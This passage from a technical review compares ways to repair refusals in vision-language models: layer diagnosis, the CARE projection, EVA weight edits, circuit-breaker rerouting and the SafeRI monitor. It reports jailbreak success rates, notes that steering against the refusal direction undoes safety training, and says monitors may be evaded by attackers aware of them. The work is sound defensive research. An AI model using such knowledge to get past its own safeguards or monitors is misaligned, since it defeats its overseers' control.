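Giving the default layer a large weight would help protect normal use. A low average ASR could still hide one layer with a high ASR, so the researchers would need to report the worst layer's ASR as well as the mean. Total training might not need to increase much, because each batch would still use only one layer. A similar approach worked for Azizi and colleagues, who varied the number of loops at random during safety training. But their model was text-only and built to run at varying depths, while LLaVA-1.5's projector has adapted only to layer 23.

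A limited search found no published attempt to safety-train a vision-language model across many image-encoder layers. One possible starting point is *TGIF-LLaVA-v1.5-7B*, a version of LLaVA-1.5 available on Hugging Face that uses the text to guide how it combines image layers. Its developers built it to reduce hallucination (descriptions of things that aren't in the picture). The mixture of layers can vary with the question, so safety training would need to cover the mixtures that harmful requests produce.

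## Choosing which layers to edit, steer or monitor

In L-PPO, gradients determine which weights change. Other repairs require a developer to pick a layer of the language model and then correct its hidden states, edit its weights or monitor it for signs of harm. The layer where diagnosis finds the clearest signal is not necessarily the best one to change. A clear signal at layer 17 may result from computation in layers 10 to 16, and an edit at layer 8 would leave more layers to turn the change into a refusal. In recent studies, layers before or around the middle have mostly worked best, though sometimes by a very small margin.

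### Diagnosing a layer and then repairing it

Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) did both steps on the same two models, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*. They blocked different layers of the language model in turn and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on two sets of harmful requests, using a HarmBench classifier as the judge. ASR rose most when they blocked layers 12 to 14 of Qwen2.5-VL and layers 16 to 18 of LLaVA-OneVision.

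Blocking these layers raised the ASR, which means that the model refuses less without them, so they probably contribute to refusals. If they were pathways for unsafe behaviour, as the paper describes them, blocking them should have lowered the ASR. Within layers 16 to 18 of LLaVA-OneVision, disabling the feed-forward networks raised the ASR more than replacing the learned attention pattern with a uniform one. The evidence from copied weights and single neurons also pointed to feed-forward networks.

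To find where harmful and harmless inputs separate, Fu and colleagues recorded LLaVA-OneVision's hidden states for 500 jailbreak inputs from a benchmark called JailBreakV and 500 ordinary questions from MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills. They reduced the states to fewer dimensions and computed three scores at each layer. One of them, the silhouette coefficient, compares an input's average distance $a$ from its own group with its average distance $b$ from the other group:

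$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Three measures of the separation between the two classes began to rise at about layer 16, peaked at layer 17 and then declined. The first is near 1 when the classes are compact and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. The second, the Mahalanobis distance, measures the gap between the classes relative to their spread, so the same gap gives a larger distance when the classes are narrow. The third measures how distinct the classes are.

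The peak agrees well with the blocking result, but it may not reflect harm alone. Jailbreak inputs and MM-Vet questions also differ in style, length and image type, and a layer that separated them by those features would score just as well. Harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones would make a fairer comparison.

### Removing the harmful directions

The repair, called CARE, looks for directions in the feed-forward output along which harmful inputs vary much more than harmless ones. Let $C_m$ and $C_b$ be the covariance matrices for harmful and harmless inputs, which record how much the outputs vary along every direction. CARE solves

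$$C_m u = \lambda\, C_b u$$

where $\lambda$ is the ratio of harmful to harmless variance along the direction $u$. Suppose that harmful inputs have a variance of 9 along one direction and harmless inputs a variance of 1, while both have a variance of 100 along another. A search for the largest variance among harmful inputs would choose the direction with 100, although it doesn't distinguish the groups at all. CARE would choose the direction with 9, because its ratio is 9 instead of 1.

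CARE keeps the 256 directions with the highest ratios as the columns of a matrix $U$. When the model runs, CARE replaces the feed-forward output $h$ with

$$h' = (I - UU^{\top})\,h + \beta\, UU^{\top} h_{\text{benign}}$$

The formula is meant to remove the part of $h$ that lies along the harmful directions and to put back some of what a harmless input would have there. CARE computes separate corrections from image and text tokens and blends them, without changing any weights.

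As printed, the formula does this only if the columns of $U$ have length 1 and are perpendicular, but the paper's derivation scales them by the harmless variance. Along a direction with a harmless variance of 1/4, the column has length 2, and the formula multiplies that part of $h$ by $1 - 4 = -3$, which triples and reverses it. The released code may handle this correctly. The paper also gives a proof that the projection multiplies a squared measure of harmful content by at most $1 - \lambda_k$, where $\lambda_k$ is the smallest ratio kept. If harmful inputs vary more than harmless ones along all the chosen directions, $\lambda_k$ is above 1 and the bound is negative, which a squared measure cannot satisfy. The support for CARE therefore comes from its test results.

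| Model | Requests | ASR, no repair (%) | ASR, CARE (%) | ASR, random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | JailBreakV | 45.7 or 22.0 | 7.0 | 23.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | MM-SafetyBench | 36.5 | 9.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | JailBreakV | 20.0 | 6.6 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | MM-SafetyBench | 36.3 | 8.7 | 36.1 |

The random-direction control is the most convincing of these results. Projecting out random directions barely changed the ASR, so the improvement doesn't come from just disturbing the layer. The size of LLaVA-OneVision's improvement on JailBreakV is unclear, because the paper reports the model's ASR without the repair as 45.7% in one comparison and 22.0% in another.

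CARE made the models moderately less useful. Scores on MM-Vet fell by 5.7% for Qwen2.5-VL and 3.2% for LLaVA-OneVision. On harmless questions designed to provoke refusals, the refusal rate rose from 15.1% to 21.9%.

### How much the choice of layer changed the result

Fu and colleagues then applied the repair at different depths and averaged the ASR over groups of layers.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
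|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% (layers 1–12) | 21.7% (layers 16–24) | 23.8% (layers 25–35) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.1% (layers 1–9) | 11.5% (layers 10–18) | 13.8% (layers 19–26) |

They conclude that diagnosis led them to the best layers to repair. The LLaVA-OneVision averages give this some support, with the middle layers 5.1 points better than the early ones and 2.1 points better than the late ones. For Qwen2.5-VL, the middle layers are only 0.6 points better than the early ones, or six answers per 1,000 requests. A difference that small could easily disappear with another set of requests.

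Each middle group also contains nine layers, whereas the blocking test diagnosed only three in each model. The LLaVA-OneVision groups leave out layers 13 to 15, just before the diagnosed ones, so the averages can't show whether a slightly earlier repair would have worked as well. In Qwen2.5-VL, choosing the right directions seems to matter far more than choosing the right depth.

### Rewriting weights at one layer

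*EVA* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) edits the model's weights, so the repair adds no computation when the model runs. It treats a feed-forward network as a kind of memory, in which the last weight matrix, $W$, turns an internal vector $k$, the key, into an output $v = Wk$. EVA changes $W$ so that the keys produced by harmful content lead to a refusal.

For each harmful request, GPT-4o first picks out the word that carries the harmful intent. EVA places that word in several different texts and averages the keys at its position. If the request comes with a picture, EVA also finds the image token that the harmful word attends to most and averages its keys in the same way. An optimiser then searches for an output that makes a fixed refusal sentence likely while changing the model's predictions on harmless inputs as little as possible. With the keys as the columns of $K$ and the desired outputs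 as the columns of $V$, the new weights are

$$\hat W = W + R K^{\top}\left(C + K K^{\top}\right)^{-1}, \qquad R = V - WK$$

$C$ summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, calculated from Wikipedia, and it resists changes that would affect them.

A simplified case shows how this keeps the edit narrow. Suppose there is one harmful key, of length 1, and $C$ is 0.25 times the identity matrix. The edit then moves the output for that key $1/1.25$, or 80%, of the way to the desired output. The output for any key at right angles to it does not change. The method therefore works best when harmful content produces keys that differ clearly from those of ordinary content. In practice, EVA spreads the edit over several neighbouring layers, with smaller changes in the lower ones.

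To choose which layer to edit, Wang, Qiu and colleagues tried layers 4 to 28 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layers 4 to 36 of InternVL3.5-8B, measuring attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench and general ability on MM-Vet-v2 at each one. Layer 8 gave the best balance in Qwen2.5-VL, and layer 9 was best on both measures in InternVL3.5. Earlier work on editing had recommended the same layers for the underlying language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, so training on images doesn't seem to have changed which layer is best for this kind of edit.

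But the earlier recommendations come from general methods for editing what a model knows, not from a search for the layers behind refusals. Layer 8 may be good for EVA because feed-forward weight edits of any kind work well there. In Qwen2.5-VL, blocking layers 12 to 14 damaged refusals the most, and those are at least four layers after the best one to edit. The two studies used different tests, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that developers should edit the layer that a diagnostic test identifies.

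The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on the MM-SafetyBench images that combine a harmful scene with text. VLGuard, a safety fine-tuning method, used 2,977 training examples, compared with 200 for EVA.

| Model | No edit | EVA, text keys only | EVA, text and image keys | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37% | 33% | 13% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51% | 22% | 0% | 11% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 48% | 9% | 3% | 11% |

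EVA barely changed the models' MM-Vet-v2 scores. The largest drop was 1.4 points, in Qwen2.5-VL, whose score fell by 10.3 points with VLGuard. In LLaVA-1.5, editing only the text keys achieved little on these pictures, so a layer that works for text may still need image examples.

Choosing the wrong image tokens to edit did far more harm than choosing a slightly wrong layer is likely to do. Editing a random image token in Qwen2.5-VL reduced the ASR to zero but also lowered the MM-Vet-v2 score from 56.9 to 10.4. In InternVL3.5, editing two image tokens instead of one lowered the score from 69.3 to 45.4. Both edits would look successful if judged by ASR alone.

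The published tests also leave out harmless requests that sound dangerous. Such requests matter more for testing EVA than for testing most repairs, because EVA attaches a refusal to particular words, and a word such as "bomb" appears in history lessons as well as in harmful requests.

EVA remained fairly effective when attackers could adapt to it. Pictures with adversarial noise had an average attack success rate of 63.5% on the original LLaVA-1.5 and zero on the edited model. When Wang, Qiu and colleagues computed new noise against the edited model, the rate rose to 12.5%.

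### Breaking the path to a harmful answer

An older repair trains the model so that its hidden states change course once it begins a harmful answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, called this *representation rerouting*. They trained low-rank adapters on harmful answers, marked $s$ below, and harmless conversations, marked $r$. With $h$ for the original model's hidden state and $h'$ for the new one, the loss is

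$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\left(0, \cos(h_s, h'_s)\right) + c_r \lVert h_r - h'_r \rVert$$

The cosine term pushes the states for harmful answers to a right angle with the original states, so that later layers can no longer use them as before. The distance term keeps the states for harmless conversations where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the cosine term and ends with the two terms weighted equally.

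The researchers applied this loss at layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3-8B. For a sample harmful answer, the hidden states at layer 5 stayed almost the same, but those from layer 10 onwards changed sharply. The average attack success rate across ten test conditions, most of them attacks, fell from 38.1% to 3.8%.

They also applied rerouting to a version of LLaVA-NeXT built on Mistral-7B and tested it on 133 harmful requests with pictures. When they added noise computed to make the model comply, the rerouted model complied 84% less often than the original under the same attack. Its scores on two general tests stayed within 0.5% of the original's.

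Later results are less favourable. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which stronger attacks, tailored to each input, broke circuit breakers. When Wang, Qiu and colleagues compared defences on five text-only models, rerouting kept the ASR low but reduced ordinary performance more than the original paper reported. Mistral-7B's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation marked out of 10, fell from 7.93 to 5.98, whereas Zou, Phan and colleagues had measured a fall from 7.60 to 7.53 on the same version of the model. Differences in training may explain the gap, and Wang, Qiu and colleagues were presenting a competing method.

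Someone with access to a model's hidden states can also use it to undo safety training. When Zou, Phan and colleagues steered the ordinary Llama-3-8B against its refusal direction, the attack success rate rose from 12.4% to 91.2%.

### Where to place a monitor

A developer can also monitor the hidden states without changing them. Zou, Phan and colleagues trained classifiers to check the hidden state at every token of the answer, and replaced the answer with a refusal if the classifier flagged any token as harmful. The classifiers used layer 16 in Mistral-7B and the last layer in Llama-3-8B. With a small neural network as the classifier, the average ASR over five settings fell from 80.6% to 14.3% in Mistral and from 32.6% to 6.8% in Llama-3. Rerouting did somewhat better, at 11.2% and 3.1%. The attackers in this test didn't know about the monitor, so attackers who do know about it may evade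 it more often.

The Llama-3 result is interesting because HiddenDetect found that the signal about harm in a request weakens towards the last layer. A monitor that follows the answer also gets evidence from each new token, and a refusal soon looks very different from a set of instructions, even at the last layer.

*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also reads the last layer, but it redirects a harmful answer instead of stopping it. Before the model adds each token, a linear classifier called the recogniser estimates the probability that the answer is about to become unsafe. If the estimate exceeds 0.8, the system switches on a low-rank safety adapter for the next eight steps, and any later estimate above 0.8 restarts the count. The adapter takes effect one token late, because the model has already calculated the next token's probabilities by the time the system switches it on. While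 the adapter is off, the model calculates its next token exactly as the original model would.

To train the system, the researchers took harmful answers from SPA-VL, a public set of image questions with safe and unsafe responses, and marked the point just before each answer turned harmful. They trained the recogniser to flag that point and the adapter to continue from it with a short change of course, followed by a safe answer.

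The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B, where higher scores are better. XSTest, one of the five safety tests, measures both whether the model answers safe questions and whether it refuses unsafe ones.

| Version | Average of five safety tests | XSTest | Average of three general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.6 | 90.5 | 67.9 |
| Adapter switched on by the recogniser | 88.9 | 90.5 | 67.6 |
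| Adapter always on | 89.4 | 81.3 | 60.4 |

Switching the adapter on only when needed kept most of the safety gain and avoided nearly all the drawbacks. The gain looks small partly because the original model already refused most harmful requests. On held-out harmful requests from SPA-VL, unsafe answers fell from 4.5% to 0.8%. The benefit almost vanished against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. After ten attempts, the attack success rate was 24.1% with SafeRI and 25.3% without it. These percentages fit a test set of 320 requests, which would make the difference four requests.

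Results on other models were mixed. On Llama 3.2 Vision, the safety average rose by only 0.8 points, and the XSTest score fell from 89.6 to 85.5. SafeRI also slowed Qwen3.5-9B by 19% per answer on a small sample of harmful requests.

Ma and colleagues tried the adapter at three depths in Qwen3.5-9B. Placing it in the first five layers raised the safety average by 1.71 points, while placing it in the middle five or the last five raised it by 2.32. Safety scores from three training runs of the main version had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points, so the early layers are probably worse. These results give no reason to prefer the middle layers to the last ones. The recogniser detects harm, so the adapter only has to change the next words, which late layers can do too.

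The study compares positions only for the adapter, so it doesn't show whether the last layer is the best place for the recogniser. Evidence from text models suggests that monitoring several depths has some value. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) reports that writing a request in a cipher sharply weakened the signal at the layer where the model normally routes harmful requests, and that later layers recovered part of it. A monitor at that layer alone could miss such a request. The paper stresses that it hasn't validated monitoring at several depths as a defence.

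### The image encoder and the projector

None of these repairs is designed to change the image encoder or the projector. Wang, Qiu and colleagues argue for editing the language model because it holds most of the weights and handles almost all of the text generation. That makes sense for harmful requests in general, but an early exit changes what the image encoder supplies, so a developer might also want to edit the encoder.

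Safety training in the encoder, unlike training in the language model, could fail because an early exit skips the trained layers. If training changed only layers 10 to 23 of LLaVA-1.5's encoder, a model that stopped at layer 9 would receive the same features as before, so the training would have no effect. Training layers 1 to 9 would change the features at that exit, but also at every later layer, including the default, so the developer would have to check ordinary performance and refusals at all of them.

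The projector processes image features no matter which encoder layer they come from, so exiting the encoder early doesn't skip it. Retraining the projector for a new layer would help test why refusals weaken, and it could also strengthen them again with little compute. But each encoder layer would probably need its own projector, and better features wouldn't make up for a language model that had little safety training.

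The table compares the places where a developer could act. It includes L-PPO and text-guided alignment, but leaves out SafeDepth's router, which has no image input.

| Repair | Part changed | Failure addressed | Cost to ordinary performance | Tested with image features from other layers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | Feed-forward outputs, while the model runs | Jailbreaks and adversarial noise | MM-Vet down 3% to 6%, more refusals of borderline questions | No |
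| EVA | Feed-forward weights, ending near layer 8 or 9 | Harmful words and pictures | MM-Vet-v2 down at most 1.4 points, borderline questions not tested | No |
| Representation rerouting | Language-model adapters that move hidden states | Harmful answers in progress | Under 0.5% at first, larger in later text-only tests | No |
| SafeRI | Adapter in five middle layers, recogniser at the last | Answers that turn harmful | General average between 1.5 points lower and 1.2 higher, slower answers | No |
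| Text-guided alignment | How the model learns to use pictures | Harmful pictures | No drop on ScienceQA, some innocent pictures refused | No |
| L-PPO | Language-model adapters | Harmful answers after an early exit | VQA-v2 down 0.5 points | Yes |
| Retrained projector | Projector | Unfamiliar image features | Not measured | Proposal only |

Only L-PPO has results with image features from other layers. The other methods would still run after an early exit, but some may depend heavily on the default features. CARE's harmful image directions and EVA's image keys both come from those features. If features from layer 9 produced different directions and keys, CARE might remove the wrong part of the hidden state, and EVA's edited weights might not respond. SafeRI's recogniser and representation rerouting rely more on the text of the answer, so changing the layer may affect them less.

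Researchers could check this without new training. They could apply each finished repair to LLaVA-1.5, or another model that takes features from a single image layer, and change only that layer. They would also need to run the unrepaired model at the same exits and count incoherent answers separately.
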